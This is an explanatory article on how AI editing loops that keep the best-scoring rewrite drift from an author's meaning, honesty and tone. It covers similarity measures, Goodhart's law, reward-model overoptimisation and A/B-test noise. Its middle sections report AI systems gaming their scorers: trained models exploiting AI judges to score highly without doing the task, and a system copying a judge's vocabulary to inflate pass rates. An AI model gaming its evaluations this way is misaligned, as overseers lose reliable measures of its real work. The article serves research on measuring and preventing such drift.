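# Drift from human intent when AI repeatedly optimizes human-written drafts

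## How an AI editing loop works and how drift is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict which words come next from a very large body of text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions. When asked to improve an advertisement, the program writes a new version. If asked again, it will usually write a different one, because it picks its words partly at random. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, put the number of people who use AI for writing assistance in the hundreds of millions.

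In an AI editing loop, a person supplies a text, a model rewrites it, and the operator scores the rewrite by clicks, sales, ratings or rank. The better-scoring version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite, and the process repeats many times. Measuring drift means finding out how far the text ends up from what its author meant, and how much of that distance comes from optimizing for the score rather than from rewriting alone. No published study appears to follow human drafts through many rounds of real clicks while also checking whether the text stayed faithful, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the loop.

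### The loop, step by step

The loop starts from a seed draft written by a person. The model produces one or more candidate rewrites, and each candidate gets a score on the signal, the quantity the operator wants to raise. For an advertisement, the signal is often the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared. To compare versions fairly, the operator can run an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly assigned people. Where real readers are slow or expensive, a second language model, called an AI judge, can do the scoring. The operator keeps the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest. These steps make up one round, and the next round starts from the version that was kept.

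Suppose the owner of a small outdoor shop writes a two-sentence ad for wool insoles. The example and its click rates are invented.

| Version | Text | Clicks per 1,000 showings | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed draft | Our wool insoles may help keep your feet warm in wet boots. £12 a pair. | 20 | |
| Round 1 | Our wool insoles keep your feet warm in wet boots. £12 a pair. | 22 | The hedge "may help" is gone |
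| Round 2 | Our wool insoles keep your feet warm and dry in wet boots all winter. £12 a pair. | 25 | The claim is stronger: dry as well as warm, and all winter |
| Round 3 | Wet boots? Our wool insoles keep your feet warm and dry all winter. Just £12 a pair! | 28 | The tone turns from informing to selling |
| Round 4 | Still putting up with wet boots? Our wool insoles keep your feet warm and dry all winter. Just £12 a pair, while stocks last! | 31 | The tone needles the reader, and the ad hints at scarcity |

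The owner has a full stockroom and has never tested whether the insoles keep anyone dry. Nobody told the model to exaggerate. In round 2 it also produced a candidate that restored the hedge, but that version drew 19 clicks per thousand and the loop discarded it. Clicks are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, presumably customers who don't return the insoles. The loop never compared the surviving text with the seed draft.

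### Editing a text, improving a prompt, training a model

The insole loop changes the text but not the model. People also use "optimising" copy with AI to mean other processes, and where drift builds up depends on the process.

An operator can instead revise the prompt, the written instruction that the model receives, which might start as "make this ad shorter and friendlier". The operator scores the resulting ads, revises the prompt, and tries again. Any single ad may then pass through the model only once, but the final prompt reflects the results of every earlier test and is applied to every ad in the catalogue.

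In training, a developer changes the model itself, adjusting its numerical weights so that the kinds of rewrite that scored well become more likely. After that, thousands of past scores influence even a single requested rewrite.

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make rude or muddled online arguments more appropriate for discussion. Half of the training reward depended on how appropriate an automatic classifier rated the edited argument, and the other half on what share of the edits resembled human ones. Training ran through 568,592 trial outputs. They then fixed the model's weights and fed it its own output for 11 rounds. Because the model had already been heavily optimised before the first round, the number of rounds is a poor guide to how much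 optimisation has shaped a text.

### What counts as drift

Drift is any change from the seed draft in a text's meaning, honesty or tone that the author did not intend. Meaning consists of the text's claims, including their scope and certainty. Honesty is whether the impression a reader takes away matches what the author knows. Tone is the attitude and register of the wording.

Meaning, tone and honesty can change separately. Suppose the shop also sells felt insoles, and a rewrite changes the seed's "wool insoles" to "wool and felt insoles". The meaning has changed, but the ad is as honest and as plain as before. Changing "Come in and try a pair" to "Pop in and try a pair" affects only the tone. Only honesty changes if a longer product page opens with a warning that the insoles shrink in a hot wash, and a rewrite moves the warning, word for word, to the bottom. The page makes the same claims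 in the same voice, but fewer buyers will learn about the shrinking before they pay.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured this last kind of movement in *JANUS*. They built 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, each with three favourable and three adverse facts. They had 12 model configurations summarise the facts twice, once with a neutral request and once with an institutional aim, such as increasing enrolment. The aim hardly affected whether a fact appeared, but in all 12 configurations favourable facts came earlier and the wording leaned toward the aim. They counted shifts such as putting "just" in front of a maximum cost of 8,900 dollars, which keeps the figure but plays down the cost. The models wrote from a list of facts in one pass, so the experiment isolates the effect of having an aim but does not show how that effect builds up over rounds.

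Whether a change counts as drift also depends on what the author intended. If the shop owner reads round 1, knows from years of wearing the insoles that they keep feet warm, and approves the firmer sentence, the change isn't drift. But she has to have noticed it, and liking the new text as a whole is weaker evidence of her intent than approving each change. Röttger and colleagues saw this gap among 2,939 people who wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers saw the AI-assisted writers as more opinionated, more competent and more positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning of them. An operator who recorded only that final choice would find no drift, even though asking about each effect would reveal many unwanted changes.

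When nobody can ask the author, the seed draft is the only evidence of intent, and it can be poor evidence. "May help" might express real doubt, a lawyer's advice or a habit of modesty. A clumsy draft may say something its author never meant, so a rewrite that departs from it may be closer to the intent. In the experiment by Ziegenbein and colleagues, one of the edits that human raters scored highest changed "I AM an atheist" to "I am an atheist". This may have corrected stray capitals or removed emphasis the writer intended.

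### Measuring similarity

Most automatic measures of drift start from how alike two texts are. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text so that texts about similar things get similar lists. If the lists for two texts are treated as arrows *u* and *v*, their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

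Arrows score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. But the angle depends heavily on topic and wording. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a strong general-purpose embedding model to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78. After they retrained the model on examples of negation and hedging, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85, so the problem comes from particular embedding models and their training, and better ones are possible.

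The fault also occurs in working systems. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a cosine check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 altered instructions, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the changes it ranked least accurately, which suggests it would be poor at catching changes in the strength of a claim. Some other embedding models did better. When Frias matched the amount of shared wording, the two strongest scored a paraphrase above a reversal roughly 79 to 90 percent of the time. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition.

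BERTScore works at a finer grain. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, wanted a measure that gives credit for paraphrase. Older measures, which count shared words and phrases, rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is. BERTScore computes an embedding for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its context, then matches each token with its nearest counterpart in the other text. Call the embeddings of the seed draft's *m* tokens *s* and those of the rewrite's *n* tokens *t*. Then:

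$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(s_i,t_j)\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,\cos(s_i,t_j)\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, *R*, falls when the rewrite drops something from the seed, and precision, *P*, falls when it adds something. In the insole ad, dropping "may help" lowers *R* a little and adding "and dry" lowers *P* a little, but neither score reflects how much those words matter.

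A rewritten text can score high on similarity to the original even when it has lost almost all of the original's facts. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) describes a test in which language models rebuilt passages after a program had deleted nine-tenths of the text. Four people checked the facts one by one without knowing which method had produced each passage. About 3 percent of the facts had survived, yet the BERTScore, a measure of similarity, was about 0.84. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so the metric's inventors suggest rescaling a raw score *R* to (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of random sentence pairs. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same underlying model and the same scaling.

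### Checking claims, and asking people

A more direct approach is to list the claims in the seed draft and look for each in the rewrite, then do the reverse to catch additions. One automated form uses a model to estimate whether each text implies the other, a relation called entailment.

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested most of these measures on 373 small edits to clauses from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing the French for "must" with the French for "may". Each edit changes the clause's legal meaning but leaves about 93 percent of the wording unchanged. For each measure, Baral calculated how far the edits moved the score from its value for an identical pair toward its value for an unrelated pair. The edits moved the scores from embeddings and BERTScore 2 to 4 percent of the way, compared with 37 percent for an AI judge and 67 percent for two-way entailment.

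That result is weaker evidence for entailment than it looks because, as Baral points out, the edits resemble the text entailment models are trained on. When Frias tried an entailment model on altered instructions, it separated good rewrites from bad ones fairly well on one set (0.83, where 0.5 is chance) but barely at all on a separately written set (0.53).

Claim checking also has a limit that better models won't remove. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal fact-checking methods, repeats the point that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the words support. Splitting a text into separate claims may lose that inference. For example, a checker that only tested whether each fact was present would have found almost nothing wrong with the summaries in *JANUS*.

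An AI judge can in principle assess every aspect of a text at once, including tone, but its scores depend heavily on how the operator words the request. Baral's judge gave clauses with altered legal force an average of 6.69 out of 10, apparently because its scoring guide deducted one point per error and a reversal counts as one error. With a simpler instruction, the same model used 69 percent of its range on the edits, up from 42 percent under the closest comparable guide. A judge's scores therefore need to be compared with human ratings of the quality it is supposed to measure. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of documents competing for rank, reports a correlation of 0.58 between its AI judge and human raters. That judge scored accuracy, completeness and usefulness, so the correlation is not evidence that it would notice a missing "may". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu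 and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge of expressed certainty and found that it tracked the consensus of human raters somewhat better than a typical single rater did, although the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

Human raters often agree only weakly, which limits what their ratings can establish. Baral reanalysed scores that five law students had given to simplified insurance clauses. Three of the students averaged 7.61 out of 10 for preserved legal meaning, and the other two averaged 4.34. People also tend to judge a text by its overall quality, so they could approve an ad with four true sentences and one false one. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. In two collections, the labels consistently followed the average sentence more closely than the worst one; in the other two,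 the pattern was mixed. The team then reread sentences that five AI judges had all flagged in summaries people had approved. Depending on the collection, between half and nearly nine-tenths of those sentences lacked support in the source.

What raters are asked matters as much as how carefully they judge. Ziegenbein and colleagues asked people to compare versions of an argument for overall quality, and the round 11 version came first 82 percent of the time. By the measurements below, it had also moved much further from the writer's draft than the round 1 version.

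Only the author can say what she intended, but working with the model may change her views before anyone asks her. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reviews experiments in which opinionated writing assistants shifted people's attitudes, often without their noticing. After four rounds with the model, a writer may sincerely endorse a text she would have rejected at the start. Asking her beforehand which points must not change avoids this problem, provided she can foresee what the model will change.

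### The seed draft or the previous version

A loop can check each rewrite against the previous version or against the seed draft. Checking against the previous version is easier because it covers only the latest edits, but it can miss almost all of the drift from the seed draft.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss large cumulative drift. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Four steps of that size in the same direction add up to about 73 degrees, a similarity of 0.30 to the seed, even though every round would pass a threshold of 0.9. Steps in opposing directions could instead cancel out and return the text to where it began, so the check can't distinguish a text that stays near its starting point from one that is moving away from it.

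Ziegenbein and colleagues made both comparisons in an 11-round experiment. In round 1, 91.5 percent of edits stayed acceptably close to the sentence they changed, based on a threshold that 99 percent of human edits would meet. In round 11, 84.7 percent still did. Over the same rounds, BERTScore between the original argument and the current one fell from 0.74 to 0.50, while the share of arguments that the classifier accepted as appropriate rose from 42 to 66 percent. The loop was succeeding at its task, but the arguments were losing their original content even though most individual edits looked modest.

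Some evidence suggests that AI edits add up more than they cancel out. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and AI revisions of the same essays by plotting their embeddings before and after. Human revisions moved the essays a little, in various directions. AI revisions moved them a lot and mostly in the same direction, even when the AI was told to make minimal edits. The comparison covers single revisions, so it only suggests what repeated rounds would do, and it relies on embeddings, which have the weaknesses described above. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested longer chains by putting working documents from 52 professional fields through long series of delegated edits. After 20 interactions, the best models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted a quarter of the content on average, through errors that were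 few but severe.

Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful because it shows in which round a change was made. If the owner knowingly approved a change, such as "keep your feet warm" after round 1, later versions should be compared with the seed draft plus that change.

### Separating the score from the rewriting

Even a sound measurement of how far a text has moved from the seed combines drift from two causes. A model that rewrites a text ten times will change it even if nothing scores the versions, and this change is drift from rewriting. Any further drift that occurs because the loop keeps higher-scoring versions, or because the model tries to produce them, is drift from selection.

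To separate drift caused by rewriting from drift caused by selection, an experimenter runs the loop a second time without the scoring signal, using the same seed drafts, model and number of rounds. If the real loop generates five candidates per round and keeps the highest-scoring one, the control generates five and keeps one at random. Drift in the control estimates the drift from rewriting, and any additional drift in the real loop estimates the drift from selection.

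Comparing the results with rewriting without a signal leaves one objection open. An instruction to win more clicks is also an instruction to change things, and a model told only to reword a text may edit more cautiously. The extra drift might then come from having any target at all. To test this, the experimenter adds a run with a random target, an equally definite aim chosen without regard to the score, such as shorter sentences and more numerals. If the text drifts as far toward that aim as toward clicks, the extra drift is not specific to optimizing for clicks. The comparison is fair only if the random target requires about as much editing as the real one. Gao and colleagues ran such a control and found a smaller effect than with the real ranking target. They also ran a control in which the ranking continued but the documents stayed unchanged. This checks whether the measurements shift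 on their own, but it can't replace the control that rewrites without a signal.

For the insole ad, the controls would probably show that some changes came from the model's own editing habits and others from optimizing for clicks. Belem and colleagues found that most of the models they tested make a sentence sound more certain more often than less certain, even without a score to optimize, so "may help" could easily have disappeared in the run without a click signal. "While stocks last" would be harder to explain without the clicks.

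## Why keeping the best-scoring version can change the message

The insole ad grew firmer and pushier as the loop kept the versions with the most clicks. How far such selection moves a text depends on the correlation between clicks and faithfulness among the candidates, the number of candidates in each round, and the number of rounds.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Suppose a local newspaper wants headlines that bring in people who will read the story, and uses clicks as a proxy. The starting headline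 is "Council considers closing two of its nine libraries".

Regressional failure comes from the gap between the proxy and the goal, which includes luck. If the editor tests ten headlines and keeps the one with the most clicks, that headline is probably good, but luck probably also raised its click count. Its next thousand viewers will probably click less often than its first thousand.

In extremal failure, selection pushes the text into a range where the usual relationship between the score and the writer's goal no longer holds. Among the headlines reporters normally write, vivid ones may bring in more readers as well as more clicks. "Your library could be next" is more vivid than any of those, and many people who click will leave once they learn that their branch is safe.

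Causal failure happens when someone changes a feature that accompanied success without causing it. Headlines with figures may have done well because thorough reporting produces both figures and interested readers. Adding a figure to the headline of a thin story doesn't make the reporting thorough.

Adversarial failure requires another party with different aims. If the newspaper pays freelancers by the click, one of them may promise a list of doomed branches even though the article doesn't include one.

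Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure, so both can occur in any editing loop. Causal failure also becomes possible when the operator tells the model which features have done well in the past.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Much of the work measuring Goodhart's law in language models concerns reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of texts to predict which text people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings was too expensive. They treated its scores as the true ones, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized answers against the smaller models. One of their methods was best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one the smaller model scores highest.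 As *n* grew, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the true score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

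where α and β depend on the reward model. The loss grows with the square of *d*, so it eventually overtakes the gain, and the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β. The team chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then held up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

Luck alone could not have made the true score fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that if the proxy equals the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, the true score still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. They attributed most of the decline to extremal failure.

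Later theory shows that this pattern is not universal. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-*n* the average true score can change direction at most once as *n* grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If these are common enough, strong optimization can harm the goal rather than merely stop helping it.

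The same rise and fall occurs with newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model's ratings to train smaller AI judges, then trained other models to score well with those judges. With judges that gave a score directly, most of the trained models reached the maximum of 9 while their ratings from the large model fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With judges that reasoned in writing before scoring, ratings from the large model rose too, but when the team read the outputs, they found text that got high scores from both the judges and the large model without doing the task. An independent score is therefore useful only if the optimized text can't exploit it in the same way.

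All these experiments concern the general quality of an answer, usually as another model rates it, and not its faithfulness to a writer's draft.

### A model of the loop

A small amount of algebra shows how much drift a weak relationship can produce. In each round the AI writes *n* variants. Each variant has a click score *C* and a change in faithfulness *F*, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Their correlation is *r*, so

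$$F=rC+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where *Z* is unrelated to clicks. Picking the variant with the highest *C* leaves the average of *Z* at zero. If *e*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, and *b* is the average drift from rewriting, then the expected change in faithfulness per round is

$$\Delta=b+r\,e_n$$

The term *r e*ₙ is the drift from selection. For five variants *e*ₙ is about 1.16, which gives these results:

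| Correlation *r* | One round, *b* = 0 | Ten rounds, *b* = 0 | Ten rounds, *b* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.23 | −2.3 | −3.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| +0.2 | +0.23 | +2.3 | +1.3 |

The unit is the standard deviation among the variants in a single round. A correlation of −0.2 is weak, so in any one round the winner would be less faithful than the average variant only about 59 percent of the time, and an editor would hardly notice. After ten rounds, however, the average loss of faithfulness is more than two standard deviations.

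These are averages, and individual texts vary widely around them. Even with *r* = 0 and no bias, the random part of each rewrite accumulates, reaching a standard deviation of about 3.2 after ten rounds. With *r* = −0.2, roughly a quarter of texts would still end up more faithful than the model's starting point. One before-and-after pair is therefore weak evidence of whether selection caused the change, so an experimenter needs many drafts.

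Extra rounds add more drift than extra variants in a single round. If the operator generates 50 rewrites of the seed at once and keeps the best, the expected gain in click score is 2.25 and the drift at *r* = −0.2 is −0.45. Spreading the same 50 rewrites over ten rounds of five gives a drift of −2.3. The click score also rises about five times as far, so faithfulness still falls by 0.2 units for each unit of click gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that real reward optimization behaves much like picking the best of several normal draws. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40 percent.

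In the model, the variants stay equally spread out, *r* stays constant, nobody checks the text against the seed draft, and faithfulness can rise without limit. In reality, no rewrite can match the seed draft better than the seed draft itself, so a positive *r* can only restore lost faithfulness or bring a clumsy draft closer to what its author meant.

The assumption that *r* stays constant is doubtful. In the ranking simulation *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues tracked the correlation between a document's quality and its closeness to the features of top-ranked documents. Over 20 rounds, this correlation stayed positive but fell in all six subject areas, by 0.07 on average. For web documents it fell from 0.20 to 0.10. The simulation did not measure faithfulness to a draft, but a similar decline in *r* would make early rounds a poor guide to later ones. If *r* starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.05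 each round, faithfulness gains 0.58 over the first four rounds, stalls in the fifth, and ends the tenth 0.29 below where it started. An operator who checked the text after round 4 would see only the gain and conclude that the loop was safe.

### False winners

So far the loop has known each variant's true click score. Real click counts are noisy, and the noise is large compared with the improvements at stake. Suppose a headline has a click-through rate of 3.0 percent and a rewrite would raise it to 3.2 percent. Experimenters usually ask for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at a significance threshold of 5 percent. The number of views each version needs is about

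$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.03\times0.97+0.032\times0.968)}{(0.032-0.03)^2}\approx 118{,}000$$

or roughly 120,000. Five versions need 600,000 views a round, and ten rounds need six million, before any correction for comparing several versions at once.

With less traffic, many versions win by chance. If five headlines all have a true rate of 3.0 percent and each gets 10,000 views, the luckiest will show about 3.2 percent on average, which is the improvement the operator hoped to find. In the insole example, the first rewrite beat the seed draft by 22 clicks per thousand to 20. If the shop had shown each ad only 1,000 times, the better one would have won about six times in ten.

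Significance tests catch only some of these false winners. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use Bayes' rule to explain why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites are real improvements. Properly sized tests will detect 80 of them, but about 22 of the 900 rewrites that make no difference will also look significantly better by chance. So about 22 percent of the declared winners are false, not the 5 percent many people expect. The share is much higher in small tests. One published "337 percent" improvement rested on 12 conversions among 75 visitors against 3 among 82, and Kohavi and colleagues put the risk that it was false at 63 percent even on generous assumptions. In slides about the case, Kohavi (2022) calculated that detecting a 10 percent improvement would have taken more than 41,642 users per version.

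Versions that really are better also look better than they are, because a lucky result is more likely to pass the test. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of four popular web-page changes, such as rounded buttons, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were much smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Even with that many users, the team couldn't reliably measure effects on purchases, so it used clicks and additions to the shopping cart instead. An exaggerated estimate doesn't always mean a bad choice, though. *Valuing Winners*, a 2026 analysis of randomized experiments, points out that the loss from choosing wrongly depends only on which version the operator picks, not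 on how far the test overestimated it.

Noise in the click measurements reduces the drift caused by selection. If measured clicks have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true click score, both the click gain and *r e*ₙ fall by half, but the rewriter's own bias *b* stays the same. If the measurements are pure noise, the operator is choosing at random and the text drifts as it would with no click data, yet every change comes with a test result that seems to justify it.

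Testing on real readers is expensive, so operators have a reason to use predicted clicks or AI judges instead. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used predicted clicks to train an ad-writing model. Operators can afford to score thousands of variants with predictions, but a predictor that overrates exclamation marks will do so in every round, whereas luck in a click test helps a different variant each time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system that revised its own prompt. One revision copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent but didn't change the system's precision at identifying defects.

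### What would make drift level off

Nothing in the basic model stops the drift, but several things could in practice. The variants may become more alike as the AI runs out of ways to improve the text, and some rewriting chains do settle into stable wordings. If the spread among variants shrinks by a fifth each round, the total drift from selection at *r* = −0.2 levels off at about −1.2.

Readers may also limit the drift. Once an ad is shrill enough, shriller versions might lose clicks, and *r* would turn positive. But that limit depends on what readers will tolerate, which may be far from what the author meant.

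Letting the current version compete against its rewrites also helps, because with an accurate test the text would stop changing once no rewrite beat it. With small tests, rewrites that won by chance would keep replacing it. The score can therefore level off while the text continues to change, and Wahi warns that the true quality may start falling while the score is still rising.

### What penalties hold fixed

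Developers who train a model on a score often subtract penalties from it. A length penalty limits the number of words but does not directly protect their meaning. It can even reward dropping a hedge, since "keep your feet warm" is shorter than "may help keep your feet warm". In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a length correction failed to reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

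A divergence penalty subtracts a multiple β of the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model, usually the model before training. (This β is a weight the developer chooses, unrelated to the one above.) It keeps the model's general habits of writing close to the reference, which helps against gibberish and bizarre outputs. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, sets out what the penalty leaves open. For two outputs *x* and *y*, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

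$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\exp\!\left(\frac{S(x)-S(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *S* is the proxy score. If the reference model is equally likely to write "may help keep" and "keep", the first fraction on the right is 1 and the score alone decides between them. A score advantage of 2β makes the unhedged version about seven times as likely. Both phrases are ordinary English, so the penalty has no grip on the difference.

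The selection model leads to the same conclusion. Keeping the best of five variants produces a KL divergence of about 0.81, whatever the variants contain. A KL limit of 0.81 per round therefore allows faithfulness to fall by 0.23 when *r* is −0.2 and to rise by the same amount when *r* is +0.2.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that a KL penalty helps only if the reference model's habits are better than those training would otherwise produce. Tying a rewriter to a model that already makes hedged claims sound more certain, as most of the models Belem and colleagues tested did, would preserve that bias. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), resetting the reference to the current model *k* times during training is, in theory, equivalent to making the penalty *k* times weaker. In the paper's experiments, however, resets produced a higher true score than a single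 stage of training.

Experiments differ on how much divergence penalties help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty worked much like stopping early, with no better true score for a given distance from the original model, though they suspected that other settings might change this. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent their judges' scores from drifting away from the large model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that loosening the penalty can keep improving the true outcome if the proxy's large errors are very rare. If large errors are more common, a model can earn an enormous score with no real improvement despite the penalty. Large errors appeared to be very rare in the reward models they examined, but might not be in click predictors.

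Another common remedy is to select less strictly, for instance by choosing at random among the high-scoring versions. This can help when the very highest scores are the least reliable, and Khalaf and colleagues improved results this way. In the selection model, though, it reduces the click gain and the drift by the same proportion.

To keep the message from drifting, the operator has to score faithfulness as well as clicks. Suppose the loop picks the variant with the highest *C* + *wF*, where *w* is the weight on faithfulness. If clicks and faithfulness correlate at *r* = −0.2, a weight of 0.2 brings the average drift from selection to zero and reduces the click gain by only 2 percent. This assumes a perfect measure of faithfulness. A measure that correlates 0.5 with actual faithfulness, with errors unrelated to clicks, needs twice the weight and reduces the click gain by about 8 percent.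 That loss is still small, but the measure is now part of the target, and a loop that runs long enough may find rewrites that score as faithful but aren't.

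## Repeated rewriting with no score to improve

In the selection model, the rewriter's own bias, *b*, reduced the text's faithfulness by the same amount in every round. Researchers can test this assumption by having a model rewrite its own output many times without scoring the versions. This test also shows how far a text would have drifted without any clicks.

In these experiments, a model rewrites a text under a fixed instruction, such as to paraphrase, translate, pass on what matters or reorganise a file. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier versions, then rewrites the result, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Nobody in these studies asked for a more persuasive advertisement, so the results show how models drift in similar tasks and only roughly what they would do to the insole ad.

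### Facts lost and facts invented

Translation chains produce the most striking damage. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 450 English documents of 100 to 200 words, drawn equally from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The models translated each document into another language and back 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. One news item was originally about a lorry driver fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, it described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. By round 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and the story included an explosion. By round 100, a small car was receiving the money.

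The team measured the damage with FActScore, which splits the current version into small claims and has another model check each one against the original. On the news items, Llama lost factual accuracy four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. When the chain passed through four languages in every round, about 5 percent of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4 percent after 100.

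Much of this reflects how poorly small models handle Thai, so a smaller English-only test is closer to copy editing. Llama, Mistral and a third model, Gemma-2-9B, rephrased 30 news items 100 times and were supposed to keep the full meaning. The wording moved away from the original quickly. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the last round. Chains that mixed the models did worse than Llama alone.

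FActScore starts from the claims in the current version, so it detects invented claims but not omitted ones. To count omissions, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries, marked 26 details in it, and passed it through 100 separate chains of 100 steps each, using Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 8.8 details survived, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps. The chains tended to keep the main names and the cost but lose quotations, percentages and hedges.

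The model in that experiment was told to share "the important parts", which encourages it to leave things out. A model told to paraphrase would presumably keep more, so the levelling off is more informative than the number nine. Once a version contains only what the model treats as important, the same instruction gives it little reason to cut further. Readers rated the final versions as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. An operator who relied on readers' impressions could easily mistake the loss of facts for an improvement.

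### Tone and wording settle down

Repeated rewriting can change a text's tone even if every fact survives. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave 20 human-written texts to six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each combination of text, model and task ran five times for 50 rounds. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

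The team was looking for attractors, values toward which texts move wherever they start. For each property, they fitted a straight line relating its value after 50 rounds to its value in the original:

$$y_{50}=a+s\,y_0$$

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the attractor, *a*/(1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* measures the strength of the pull toward it. Suppose that for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, *a* is 6 and *s* is 0.5, so the attractor is 12. A text that starts at 20 falls to 16 after 50 rounds and 14 after 100, while one that starts at 8 rises to 10 and then 11.

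All the combinations had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which soon dropped to nearly zero. A furious letter to the council would come out civil even if its author wanted it to sound angry. Paraphrasing had the weakest pull of the three tasks and left the spread of positive and negative texts mostly unchanged. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them.

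A single rewrite was a poor guide to how a chain of rewrites would end. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one round but much more toxic by round nine. The models and the word-counting tools that scored positivity and difficulty are now old, but the point about single rewrites doesn't depend on them.

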